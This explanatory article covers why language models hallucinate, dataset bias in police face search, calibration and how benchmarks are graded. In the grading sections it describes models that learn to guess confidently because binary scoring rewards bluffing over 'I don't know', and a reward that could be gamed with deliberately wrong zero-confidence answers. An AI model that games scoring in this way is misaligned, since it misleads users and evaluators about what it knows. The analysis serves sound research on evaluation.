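# Technical failures of AI systems: hallucination, dataset bias and the tests meant to catch them before deployment

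## What hallucination, dataset bias and pre-deployment testing mean

An AI system hallucinates when it produces plausible statements that are false or unsupported by the source they should be based on. Dataset bias is a systematic difference between a dataset and the people, things or facts that its users take it to represent. Both can occur without bad intent, and a good average score can mask them. Developers therefore test a system before deploying it for real use.

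*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of an invented fact. In May 2025, the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-source language model, for Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports uneven error rates in the software British police use to compare unknown faces with custody photographs. The laboratory ran 3,914 searches for people who were not in its test database of about 180,000 images, so every match was false. At one setting, 2.7% of the searches returned a match. The rate was 0.04% for White subjects, 4.0% for Asian subjects, 5.5% for Black subjects and 9.9% for Black women. The laboratory did not examine the images on which the manufacturer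 had trained the software, so the results show a gap in error rates but not its cause.

### How these systems learn

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. A program picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The model may assign nearly all the probability to one token after "The capital of France is", but spread it over many dates after "Adam Kalai was born on". Completing the second sentence several times can then produce fluent sentences with different dates.

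The probabilities come from training in two stages. In pretraining, a procedure adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make the tokens that come next in a very large body of text more probable. Kalai and colleagues prove that this stage alone leads to errors, even if the text contains none. Post-training then turns the model into an assistant, often by rewarding the answers that people or other models prefer. Many products add retrieval, in which a program fetches documents from a database or the web and places them in the prompt, the text that the model receives. The model can then use the documents as well as what it learned in training.

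A classifier has the narrower job of sorting inputs into fixed classes, such as spam and not spam, and it learns from correctly labelled examples. Developers then measure it on separate examples, because it may have only memorised the ones it learned from. Kalai and colleagues analyse a classifier that must sort an equal mix of valid statements and errors. There is a rule to learn for spelling statements, such as "There are 2 D's in LADDER" (valid) and "There are 3 L's in SPELL" (error), but not for statements about people's birthdays. A classifier could memorise every birthday statement in its training data and score 100% on those, and only separate test data would show that it does no better than a coin toss on people who were not in the training data.

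Researchers often split the data further. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) trained a component that decides which of a model's answers to release. They used 2,000 trivia questions for training, 500 for development, 500 for adjusting the component's confidence figures and another 2,000 for the final test. If they had chosen their settings using the test questions, the final score would have made the component look better than it was.

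Testing a model on separate data does not catch every flaw, because training and test sets from the same source share the same quirks. Suppose most X-rays of sick patients in a collection come from one hospital, whose machine prints a small mark in the corner. The mark is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the right answer in the training data but not in general. Using the mark will raise a classifier's score on a test set from the same collection.

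Face search software gives each pair of pictures a similarity score and reports a match if the score reaches a threshold set by the operator. A higher threshold reduces false matches but makes the software miss more people who are in the database. At 0.8, the setting used for the figures above, the National Physical Laboratory found that 99.0% of searches for people in the database succeeded. At 0.9, there were no false matches, but the success rate fell to 91.9%.

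### Hallucination: against the source, against the world

Researchers commonly classify hallucinations by what they contradict. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the material in the prompt. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in all ten trials, although the word in the prompt has only one. An extrinsic hallucination contradicts something outside the prompt, as the invented birthdays do.

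Another distinction is between false statements and unsupported ones. Suppose a user pastes in a short text about the Eiffel Tower and asks for a summary. The text gives the city and the year of the fair for which the tower was built, 1889, but no height. If the summary says the tower is 330 metres high, the figure is correct but the text doesn't support it. A reader who checks the text won't find the height, and with an obscure tower, adding details that the text lacks could easily produce an invented height. Conversely, if the text misprints the year as 1899 and the summary repeats it, the summary is faithful to the text but gives the wrong answer to someone who wants to know when the fair took place.

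A claim can also be false when its citation is correct. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a claim that a well-known set of test questions covers "time-sensitive knowledge", with a reference to the paper that introduced the set. That paper exists and the reference is correct, but the paper contradicts the claim because it requires answers that do not change over time.

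Researchers disagree about what "hallucination" means. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) reserves the term for output that is inconsistent with the prompt or the training data, and treats correctness about the world as a separate matter, factuality. In the paper's example, a model whose training data ends in 2023 is asked where the latest Summer Olympics were held and answers "Tokyo". The answer is out of date but consistent with the training data, so it is not a hallucination under this definition. The distinction matters in practice because the remedies differ. Training a model to decline when it is unsure reduces hallucination without adding knowledge, while retrieval supplies knowledge.

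Outsiders can rarely inspect the training data, so the narrower definition is hard to apply, as Fan and colleagues admit even though they share it. Bang and colleagues get around this by drawing questions from Wikipedia, which they assume most advanced models have trained on. But a wrong answer can still harm someone who acts on it, even if it matches some old text. The wider definition, which covers output that is false or unsupported, therefore suits testing better.

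### Dataset bias and unfairness

Fan and colleagues distinguish hallucination from several other sources of wrong answers, including stale or skewed training data. The skew is bias in the statistical sense. Suppose that half of a clinic's patients are women, but only 20% of the records in a dataset are women's. Chance could explain that gap in a sample of ten records but not in one of ten thousand, and adding another ten thousand records collected the same way would not correct it.

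Bias of this sort is different from unfairness. A dataset can under-represent a group without doing harm if the group's cases resemble everyone else's. An accurate dataset can still lead to unfair results. For example, an accurate record of whom a firm hired over twenty years reflects any prejudice its managers had when hiring.

Testers can directly measure differences in performance between slices, which are subsets of the data such as one language or one age group. Deciding whether a difference is unfair requires a further judgement. The National Physical Laboratory counts a system as equitable if performance does not vary between groups, if the variation is not statistically significant, or if it has no consequence for the people concerned in actual use. The result can therefore depend on the match threshold. The gap between Black and White subjects was clear at a threshold of 0.8. At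 0.85, the false match rates were 0.6% for Black subjects and 0.0% for White subjects, which was not a statistically significant difference. With 401 volunteers, that is weaker than showing there is no gap.

A false match can make suspects of people whose pictures are in the database, and their risk also depends on whom the police are looking for. When the laboratory gave each group equal weight among the searches and applied no threshold, white men made up 13% of the wrong top candidates. When it weighted the searches by arrest numbers, they made up 47%. The laboratory concluded that the mix of searches can affect the outcome more than the algorithm's bias does. Other face recognition products are also unevenly accurate. Singal (2026) reports in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* that gaps between groups persist in the latest tests by the US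 National Institute of Standards and Technology.

### Confidence, abstention and shift

Confidence is the probability that a model assigns to its answer being right. The model may state it, or testers may have to extract it. Terven and colleagues give the model a question with a proposed answer, ask whether the answer is correct, and compare the probabilities of the tokens "True" and "False". If these are 0.72 and 0.08, the confidence is 0.72 / (0.72 + 0.08), or 90%.

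A model is calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy. Of 100 answers given with 80% confidence, a calibrated model gets about 80 right, and one that gets 55 right is overconfident. A calibrated model can still be inaccurate. If a model is right half the time and reports 50% confidence for every answer, it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence reports don't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

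Abstention means declining to answer, for example with "I don't know". If a model gets 54 of 100 questions right, gets 6 wrong and abstains on 40, its coverage (the share of questions it answers) is 60%, and its selective risk (the share of those answers that are wrong) is 10%. Binary grading gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for an error or an abstention, so the model scores 54. Guessing on the other 40 could have raised its score but not lowered it.

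A hallucination rate is the share of errors in a stated set of answers or claims, and it means little without its denominator. With the same numbers, six errors are 6% of all the questions, 10% of the answers given and 13% of the questions that the model failed to get right. Benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with a fixed way of scoring, use different denominators. For short questions, Bang and colleagues count wrong answers as a share of those the model attempted. For most of their tasks, Fan and colleagues break long answers into single claims and count the unsupported ones as a share of those they could check. They check claims with a model judge, a language model that grades the output of another, which adds some error. Their judge agreed with the human consensus on whether a source supports a claim 87.9% of the time, while two human annotators agreed with each other 92.5% of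 the time.

Such figures apply only to the data used to measure them. Distribution shift is a difference between those data and the data a system receives in use. Suppose a model correctly answers 90% of questions in standard English and 60% of those in a dialect. It scores 88.5% on a test set with 5% dialect questions, but 75% among users who write half their questions in dialect, even though the model is the same. When the difference develops after release, engineers call it drift.

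Terven and colleagues deliberately created a shift by adjusting their answer selector's confidence scores on one set of trivia questions, TriviaQA, and applying the same adjustment to another, NQ-Open. On TriviaQA, the selector released 30.9% of the answers, and 14.5% of those were wrong. On NQ-Open, it scored worse than a system that always abstains, under a scoring rule that penalises errors.

### Where a failure can be caught

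A team has five chances to catch a failure, and each gives it something different to look at.

1. Data. Before training, the team can count who and what is in the dataset and look for wrong labels. This could reveal a shortage of pictures of Black women. It would not reveal the birthday problem, where there may be no faulty record to find.
2. Trained model. The team runs the finished model on cases with known answers and breaks the results down by slice, as the laboratory did.
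3. Single answer. Someone, or another program, checks one output before anybody relies on it. Asking for the birthday three times and comparing the dates would have been enough.
4. Limited release. A small group of users works with the system, so that its mistakes reach few people while the team learns from them.
5. Full use. Complaints, audits and running measurements bring out what the earlier checks missed.

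British police had face search in full use for years before the gap in its error rates became public. They added it to their national database in 2013 and upgraded it in 2021, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025), and the government commissioned the independent test in winter 2023. Forces run about 25,000 searches a month. Throughout this time, a trained operator and an investigating officer have both had to review each match.

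The laboratory did testing in the strict sense, which means measuring a fixed version of a system on prepared cases whose right answers the testers know. Validation means checking whether the system does its job for its real users in its real setting. (This causes some confusion because machine learning engineers also use "validation set" for the development data on which they compare versions.) The laboratory used mostly good, sharp photographs and did not test the officers' review. Police inspectors later looked at how the police used facial recognition in practice, and Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026) relays the Guardian's account of their findings. The inspectors found problems that a test of the algorithm alone could not have revealed. Users had submitted blurred pictures and pictures with several faces, and some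 investigators did not know that a match is a lead that needs further enquiries, not evidence.

Monitoring means measuring how a released system performs on the cases it meets in use. The government had the replacement algorithm independently tested before deployment. A second Home Office *Summary* (2025) reports settings that combine high accuracy with no significant variation between groups, and says that both accuracy and variation will be monitored in use. Monitoring is harder than testing because in live use there are no known right answers to check the results against. A false match may be counted only if an officer follows it up and finds the wrong person.

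## How pretraining makes a model state falsehoods

The text used in pretraining is full of dates, names and titles, so a model that imitates it will produce them too, even when the training data contained too little information to get them right. Kalai and colleagues proved a theorem based on this idea in a September 2025 paper. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) published a revised version of the paper in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

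The proof relates writing to the easier task of judging whether a finished statement is valid. Anyone who can read a model's probabilities can use them to classify statements as valid or invalid, and the mistakes in that classification set a minimum for the model's error rate in writing. When no method can classify the statements well, as with birthdays missing from the training data, a model that closely imitates the text has to make errors.

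### From writing statements to judging them

Kalai and colleagues divide all plausible strings of text, leaving out gibberish, into valid strings, V, and errors, E. The training data are sampled from a distribution p, which gives each string a probability of appearing. They assume that p gives errors zero probability, so the model's errors cannot come from bad data. The model has its own distribution, p̂, and its error rate, err, is the total probability that p̂ gives to errors.

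The Is-It-Valid problem is the earlier task of sorting an equal mix of valid strings and errors, with the valid ones drawn from p and every error equally likely. To use the language model as a classifier, look up the probability it gives to a string and compare it with 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors. If the probability is higher, the classifier labels the string valid, and otherwise an error. The share of cases it gets wrong is err_iiv. The theorem connects the two rates:

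err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The term |V|/|E| is the number of valid strings divided by the number of errors, which is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. The last term is δ = |p̂(A) − p(A)|, where A is the set of strings above the threshold. It is the difference between the probability that the model gives to A as a whole and the probability that the text gives to it.

Suppose there are ten people and the text mentions their birthdays equally often. There are 10 valid statements and 3,640 errors, so the threshold is 1/3,640. By chance, the training data include only eight of the birthdays. The model memorises these and gives each a probability of 10%, as the text does. It spreads the other 20% evenly over the 730 possible statements about the remaining two people. Each statement gets 1/3,650, just under the threshold, so the classifier labels all 730 as errors and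 is wrong about the two true ones. These two each make up 5% of the test cases, so err_iiv is 10%. Both the model and the text give 80% of their probability to the eight memorised statements, so δ is zero. By the theorem, the error rate must be at least 20% − 0.3%, or 19.7%. The actual rate is 19.9%, because 728 of the 730 statements are false.

The proof deals with each side of the threshold in turn. The classifier mistakes every error above the threshold for a valid string. Each such error makes up at most 1/(2|E|) of the test cases, but the model produces it with probability greater than 1/|E|, so it adds at least twice as much to err as to err_iiv. Below the threshold, the strings the classifier gets wrong are the valid ones, and their total probability in the text is twice their share of the test cases. The model gives the strings below the threshold the same total probability as the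 text does, to within δ. It gives each valid string there at most 1/|E|, and so at most |V|/|E| to all of them together, which leaves the rest of that probability for errors.

The model in the example would never state a false birthday if it moved its spare 20% of probability to "I don't know", which counts as valid. The strings above the threshold would then have 100% of the model's probability but only 80% of the text's, so δ would be 20% and the theorem would no longer imply any errors. The argument therefore depends on whether training keeps δ small.

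### Why training tends to make δ small

Pretraining minimises cross-entropy loss, the average of −log p̂(x) over the strings x in the text. A string that the model gave a probability of 50% has a loss of 0.69, and one with a probability of 1% has a loss of 4.6. The loss grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. The model that answers "I don't know" gives zero probability to the two missing birthdays, so its loss would be infinite if either appeared in new text.

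Kalai and colleagues also give a more general argument. Multiply the probability of every string in A by a factor s, then rescale all the probabilities so that they add up to 100% again. Apart from a constant, the loss is now

L(s) = −p(A)·log s + log(1 − p̂(A) + s·p̂(A))

At s = 1, where nothing has changed yet, the slope of this curve is p̂(A) − p(A), and its absolute value is δ. If the model gives A a probability of 90% and A's probability in the text is 80%, the slope is 0.1, and a slightly smaller s would reduce the loss. At a minimum of the loss, the slope is zero, so δ must be zero. This assumes that the model is flexible enough to make the adjustment and that the loss covers all the text the data came from, because a model that only memorized its training data would do very well on that data and very badly on anything new.

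A small δ is a weak form of calibration and does not require knowledge. A model that gives every string the same probability has a δ of zero, since no string is above the threshold. The 2025 paper reprints OpenAI's charts for GPT-4 as evidence that real models are calibrated after pretraining. In those charts, GPT-4 is well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning, a form of post-training. This evidence is indirect, because choosing between four letters is a much narrower task than writing a statement.

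### Facts that appear once

Some facts follow from rules and others have to be memorised. No rule determines that the novel *The Shining* came out in 1977, so a model must learn the year through repetition, as *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) points out. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), Kalai and Vempala first proved that calibrated models must hallucinate on arbitrary facts like this. Their analysis did not include prompts or abstentions, and the 2025 paper adds both.

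In the newer version, each prompt c asks for one fact, such as a person's birthday. The right answer is picked at random from a fixed set, independently of the answers to other prompts. The text may also contain "I don't know" as a response. A prompt is a singleton if it appears exactly once among the N training examples with an answer other than "I don't know". The singleton rate, sr, is the number of singletons divided by N. If ten examples give Ann's birthday five times, Bob's three times, and Carla's and Dev's once each, the singleton rate is 2/10, or 20%, even though two of the four prompts are singletons.

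The singleton rate (sr), the share of training examples whose fact appears only once, is a good estimate of how often the next example would need an answer that is missing from the data. If one example is removed from the training data at random, the chance that it is a singleton is sr, and a singleton's prompt has no answer in the remaining data. This is Alan Turing's "missing mass" estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953.

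For such a prompt, the training data contain no information about the right answer, so one can imagine that someone draws the answer only after training has finished. Suppose the classifier built from the model labels k of the 365 dates as valid. It then rejects the right date with probability 1 − k/365 and accepts a share of k/365 of the wrong ones. The Is-It-Valid test weights the right date and the wrong dates equally, so the classifier is wrong half the time, whatever k is. That makes err_iiv at least about half of sr, and the factor of 2 in the bound turns this back into sr. Theorem 2 of the preprint (Theorem 3 in *Nature*) adds the corrections. With a probability of at least 99%,

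err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here min|E_c| is the smallest number of wrong answers for any prompt, which is 364 for birthdays. The 2 stands for the two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know". The third term allows for chance in the sampling and shrinks as the number of examples grows.

Kalai and colleagues give the example that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, one should expect hallucinations on at least 20% of birthday facts. Their full formula gives a lower minimum. With 100 million training examples, it is 20% − 0.5% − 1.5% − δ, or about 18% − δ. With one million, the sampling term rises from 1.5% to 11.8%, and the minimum falls to about 8% − δ.

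Kalai and colleagues' theorem also gives an upper bound on the error rate of a calibrated model that memorises every answer it has seen, abstains as often as the text does, and otherwise picks an answer at random. This model's error rate is at most sr − sr/(max|E_c| + 1) + 13/√N. With plenty of data, the upper and lower bounds are close together, so in this setting a calibrated model that makes full use of its data has an error rate close to the singleton rate.

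| Training examples (singleton rate 20%) | Sampling term | Floor, before subtracting δ | Ceiling for the memorising model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 32.9% | none | 24.1% |
| 1 million | 11.8% | 7.7% | 21.2% |
| 100 million | 1.5% | 18.0% | 20.1% |
| 10 billion | 0.2% | 19.3% | 20.0% |

The 20% is an assumption, not a measurement of a real training set. The resulting error rates are shares of all responses, including abstentions, and assume that prompts appear as often as they do in the training text. Questions about famous people therefore count for more than questions about obscure ones. If every fact of some type appears many times, as country capitals do, the singleton rate is zero and there is no minimum error rate. Models rarely get capitals wrong.

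Several of the other assumptions probably make the floor too low for real use. These are that each fact can be written in only one way, that the text contains no errors, and that users ask about the same things in the same proportions as the text. Kalai and colleagues expect more errors where these conditions fail. The assumption that answers are random makes the floor too high where answers are partly predictable. Birthdays fit the assumption, but a person's name can hint at a birthplace, and a model that learns such patterns will guess better than chance.

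The framework also defines errors crudely. It counts a biography with one wrong date the same as a biography with twenty. Its definition does not cover answers that are valid for the prompt as written but useless to the person asking, such as an answer about mobile phones when the person meant landlines.

### Errors with other causes

DeepSeek-V3 miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK" even though the word was in the prompt, so a missing fact can't explain the error. The model probably failed because it receives the word as tokens, such as D, EEP, SEE and K, rather than as letters. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, spelled the word letter by letter and counted one D. If the two models had similar training data, as Kalai and colleagues assume, V3 was a poor model for the task.

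The theorem also sets a minimum error rate for models of a given type. Let opt be the lowest misclassification rate that any model of that type can reach on the Is-It-Valid problem. On multiple-choice questions with C options and no abstention, every model of that type has an error rate of at least 2(1 − 1/C)·opt. Trigram models, which were common in the 1980s and 1990s, predict each word from the two before it. Suppose one has to complete "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of" with either "her mind" or "his mind". Both openings end in "out of", so the model makes the same prediction for each, however much training data it has. This makes opt 1/2 and the error rate at least 1/2.

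Invented references to books and articles fit the theory less well. Publications usually appear in several places, such as CVs, web pages and the reference lists of other papers, so their singleton rate should be low. Kalai and Vempala concluded that there was no statistical reason for pretraining to cause hallucinations about publications. Yet in *Nature*, Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that invented references have been a prominent source of hallucinations, and suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database would. A low singleton rate therefore doesn't guarantee accuracy, which is consistent with the theorem because it only sets a minimum.

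Some answers are too hard to compute. Suppose the training text contains encrypted messages, each followed by its correct decryption. Without the key, no efficient method can tell a correct decryption from a random message. A model that imitates this text will still offer decryptions, and nearly all of them will be wrong. Kalai and colleagues show that if the classifier does no better than chance at telling the two apart, the model's error rate is at least 1 − 2/(|M| − 1) − δ, where |M| is the number of possible messages. With a million possible messages, this lower bound is more than 99.99% minus δ.

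Distribution shift can also cause errors. The paper's example is the question "Which is heavier, a pound of feathers or a pound of lead?", which may be rare in the training data. Distribution shift may also contribute to letter-counting errors, since people seldom write down how many Ds a word has. But R1's success at counting letters suggests to Kalai and colleagues that poor model fit matters more.

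Finally, the training text contains falsehoods. The theorem assumes it has none, but earlier studies cited in the paper found that models repeat common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and false medical claims from their training data. Cross-entropy loss encourages this because it rewards matching the text, whether or not the text is true. If 30% of the sentences on a subject repeat a myth, a model that matches the text will repeat it about 30% of the time.

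A popular myth appears many times in the training text, so the model can learn it as firmly as a true fact and give the same wrong answer whenever someone asks. Asking three times and comparing the answers exposed the invented birthdays, but it may not expose a myth. Correcting the training text would help with myths but not with facts that the text lacks. According to Kalai and colleagues, post-training already reduces some myths.

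Repeated text can cause errors even when it is accurate. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) proposes a different theory, in which the model chooses between two candidates and picks the one more common in the pretraining data, even though the prompt points to the other. For example, if a prompt describes an obscure chemist who shares a surname with a famous physicist, the model might answer with the physicist's discoveries. This theory and the singleton theorem, which attributes errors to facts that are too rare, can both be right, since the theorem concerns gaps in the model's knowledge, while overly common associations can keep the model from using information in the prompt.

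### What experiments have found

Outsiders can seldom count the facts that appear only once in a commercial model's training data, so researchers test the theory on small models or use a substitute for frequency. In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) tested n-gram models, which predict each word from the few before it, and larger language models that learned from examples in the prompt. They varied how often facts were repeated and found that hallucination followed the share of one-off facts, as the theory predicts. They also gave some training examples extra weight, which changed the models' calibration without changing the share of one-off facts. This is the most direct support for the theorem, because the experimenters controlled both of the quantities in it. It is less certain how well the result carries over to models trained on trillions of words.

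*Dreaming Up Authors* (2026) reports a test that asked models who had written various academic papers. It used citation counts as a stand-in for how often a paper appears in training data. The more citations a paper had, the less often the models named the wrong authors, and this held across models and disciplines.

*Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (2026) reports a different result for models that had to match medical phrases to codes in SNOMED CT, a standard catalogue of clinical terms. The researchers compared how often each concept occurred in 100,000 hospital discharge summaries with how often the models invented a code for it. The correlation was −0.04, so frequency explained less than 0.2% of the variation.

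Neither study counted facts in the training data. Citations are probably the better substitute for such a count, since papers and their reference lists are widely available online, while discharge summaries are mostly private. A common illness may appear in thousands of summaries while its code rarely appears on the web. The medical result is therefore weak evidence against the theorem, but it is a good reason not to assume that a model will be reliable on whatever is common in one's own field.

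### The dispute over inevitability

*Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) argues that any language model used as a general problem solver will sometimes hallucinate. The paper treats both the model and the truth as computable functions, meaning functions that a program can compute, and defines hallucination as any disagreement between them. Learning theory shows that no such model can learn every computable function.

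Proofs of this type use a diagonal argument. If all possible models and all possible questions are listed in order, the true answer to the first question can be defined to differ from the first model's answer, the true answer to the second question to differ from the second model's, and so on. Every model then gets at least one question wrong. Cossio (2025), in *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models*, concludes that developers should aim to reduce and manage hallucinations rather than eliminate them, with outside help such as retrieval and human checks.

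The diagonal argument does not show how often the wrong answers occur, and they may be answers to questions nobody would ask. In *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) accept that hallucinations are inevitable in this sense but argue that they can be rare enough not to matter. If so, the proof does not explain the invented birthdays.

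Other papers find a trade-off between breadth and validity, among them *Language Generation in the Limit* (2024) by Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan and *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2025) by Alkis Kalavasis and colleagues. According to Kalai and colleagues' summary of these results, for broad classes of languages, any model that goes beyond its training examples will either produce some invalid strings or fail to produce the full range of valid ones.

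Kalai and colleagues reply that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models, which have been through pretraining but not post-training. They describe a program that looks up a fixed set of questions in a database, sends sums to a calculator and says "I don't know" to everything else. This program never hallucinates, but their own theorem implies that it must be badly calibrated, because it abstains where the text would have given an answer.

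Much of this disagreement is about definitions. Under Xu and colleagues' definition, the database program hallucinates whenever it abstains from a question that has an answer, because "I don't know" differs from the correct answer. If a hallucination is instead a false or unsupported statement, abstaining is not one, and Kalai and colleagues are right that a system can avoid hallucinating. But their program achieves perfect validity by giving up nearly all its breadth, and the example doesn't show how much breadth a useful assistant would have to give up.

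The word "only" in their reply is also easy to misread. Under the theorem, calibrated models must make errors, but a model may still make them after post-training has disturbed its calibration. In November 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked three finished assistants what "PGGB" stands for, and all three answered incorrectly. GPT-5 offered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", DeepSeek offered "Perfect Guard Group Buy", and Claude Sonnet 4.5 named an investment fund.

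The *Nature* version adds that models should be poorly calibrated after post-training. Calibration here refers to δ, the match between the model's output and the training text, rather than the usual match between confidence and accuracy. An assistant that says "I don't know" where an obituary would have given a date departs from its training text, but it can still be accurate about how likely its answers are to be right. Post-training could teach a model to abstain in such cases, although binary grading gives it no credit for doing so.

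## How grading and post-training reward guessing

Suppose someone asks a model for a stranger's birthday, and the model gives all 365 dates the same probability. Under binary grading, a guess earns 1/365 of a point on average and "I don't know" earns nothing, so guessing scores better even though the guess will almost certainly be wrong.

Kalai and colleagues prove that this holds for every question, whatever probability the model assigns to each answer being accepted. They assume that the list of plausible answers is finite and that the grader accepts at least one of them. The probabilities then add up to at least 100%, so at least one answer has a probability above zero. That answer has a positive expected score, while an abstention always scores zero. The proof also covers models that use retrieval. If a search finds nothing useful, guessing still has a higher expected score than abstaining.

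In the earlier example, a model gets 54 of 100 questions right, gets 6 wrong and abstains on 40. A second model with the same knowledge guesses on those 40 and gets 8 of them right. It scores 62 and ranks above the first model, even though it makes 38 errors instead of 6.

Kalai and colleagues accept that tests do not cause hallucinations directly. They argue that developers optimise models to do well on the best-known tests, and that these tests favour the second model.

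### The survey of ten benchmarks

Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks in mid-2025 and found that nine used binary grading. Eight of the ten came from two leaderboards, HELM Capabilities and the Open LLM Leaderboard. The other two were SWE-bench, a set of 2,294 software problems, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions from dozens of fields. SWE-bench's binary grading gives the same zero to a faulty repair and to a reply that admits uncertainty.

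The exception was WildBench, in which AI models rate replies to real users' requests from 1 to 10. Its instructions assign a 3 or 4 to a reply that doesn't help the user solve the problem, and a 5 or 6 to a fair reply with flaws such as hallucinations. An honest "I don't know" could therefore score lower than a partly invented answer.

Ten benchmarks are a small sample, and Kalai and colleagues chose them for their prominence. Less prominent tests sometimes accept "I don't know". For example, one question in BBQ, a test of social bias, describes a Christian and a Muslim fleeing the scene of a bombing and asks who probably planted the bomb. The correct answer is that nobody can tell. But choosing prominent tests makes sense, because the argument is about the tests on which developers compete.

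### Confidence targets

Kalai and colleagues propose to state a confidence target, t, in every question. The instructions tell the model to answer only if its confidence is above t. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and an error costs t/(1 − t) points. If the model's answer has a probability p of being right, its expected score is

p − (1 − p)·t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

This is positive only if p is greater than t, so answering pays only when confidence exceeds the target.

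If a model is 60% confident in an answer, its expected score under binary grading (t = 0) is +0.6, because errors carry no penalty. At t = 0.5, an error loses 1 point and the expected score falls to +0.2. At t = 0.75, the penalty is 3 points and the expected score is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so the model should abstain. (The September 2025 preprint gives this penalty as 2, a misprint that would make answering worthwhile above 67% confidence.) At t = 0.9, the penalty is 9 points and the expected score is −3.

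A target of 0.75 would also reverse the ranking of the two models above. The cautious one would score 54 − 6 × 3 = 36, and the guesser 62 − 38 × 3 = −52.

India's JEE entrance exam and earlier versions of the American SAT have penalised wrong answers. Many hallucination tests do too, but usually without telling the model. Kalai and colleagues want the instructions to state the confidence target. Otherwise, the best model depends on an unannounced penalty, with bolder models scoring better when it is low and more cautious ones when it is high. If the target is stated, a single model can adjust to it and score best at every target. They call this adjustment behavioural calibration, and testers can check it by asking the same questions at several targets and comparing the error rates.

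They also want these targets added to established benchmarks such as SWE-bench, since a good result on a separate hallucination test may count for little if a model does worse on the other benchmarks. The choice of target remains somewhat arbitrary, because the penalty should ideally match the harm an error does, and this varies with the task and the user. The scheme also has only three outcomes, so it has no category for a reply that gives the year of an event but leaves out the day because it is uncertain.

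### What post-training does to calibration

The best-known evidence that post-training harms calibration is the pair of GPT-4 charts described earlier. OpenAI published them in 2023, and they are now mainly of historical interest.

In reinforcement learning, a program scores a model's answers and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more probable. When developers train models to reason, the score is often binary, with 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for anything else. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of this scoring on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, in *Beyond Binary Rewards*. They trained it on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a set that requires combining facts from different paragraphs. They removed one of the two necessary paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third, so that the model often lacked the information it needed to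 answer.

Calibration error is the average gap between the model's stated confidence and its accuracy, calculated after sorting answers into ten bands of confidence. Ordinary reinforcement learning reduced this error from 0.53 to 0.37 on HotpotQA, which was in the training data, but raised it from 0.40 to 0.46 on six other sets of questions that were not.

Even the fall in calibration error on HotpotQA is weak evidence that the model's confidence became more reliable. After training, its calibration error was 37%, the same as the share of answers it got wrong, and its confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. A model that claimed to be certain every time would produce the same results. Calibration error probably fell because the model's accuracy rose from 39.7% to 63.0%, leaving fewer wrong answers for it to be certain about.

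The GPT-4 charts used the probabilities GPT-4 gave to the letters A to D, while Damani and colleagues used the confidence figures their model wrote out. A model can be well calibrated by the first measure and poorly calibrated by the second, so the high error before training doesn't contradict the charts.

Outsiders can rarely repeat this comparison on leading commercial models because companies seldom release the pretrained versions, but they can measure the finished products. Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, asked models for their confidence on PopQA, a set of questions that includes many obscure facts. The calibration error was 0.17 for GPT-5 mini, released in 2025, and 0.39 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, released in 2026. Some newer models are therefore still poorly calibrated, but these figures do not show how much of the error comes from post-training. The effect of post-training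 probably varies, since it shifts calibration in ways that depend on the data and the objective, according to *Do LLMs Know They Are Being Tested?* (2025).

### Rewarding accurate confidence

Damani and colleagues' remedy, which they call RLCR, is to make the model state a confidence q with each answer and to score both. The reward is

1 − (q − 1)² for a correct answer, and −q² for a wrong one.

The squared term is the Brier score, which weather forecasters have used since 1950. If an answer has a 60% chance of being right, stating 60% confidence earns 0.36 on average, while stating 100% earns 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. Stating the true probability p always earns the highest average score, which is p². Since p² grows with p, the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

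Both parts of the reward are necessary. If training scored only the confidence, a model could get a perfect score by giving answers it knew to be wrong and stating 0% confidence. The choice of penalty also matters, because a logarithmic one could still favor deliberately wrong answers. Under that penalty, the 60% answer would score −0.07 on average even with accurate confidence, while a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence would score zero.

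Damani and colleagues trained the same starting model on the same questions with each reward:

| Qwen2.5-7B | Accuracy, HotpotQA | Calibration error, HotpotQA | Accuracy, six other sets | Calibration error, six other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
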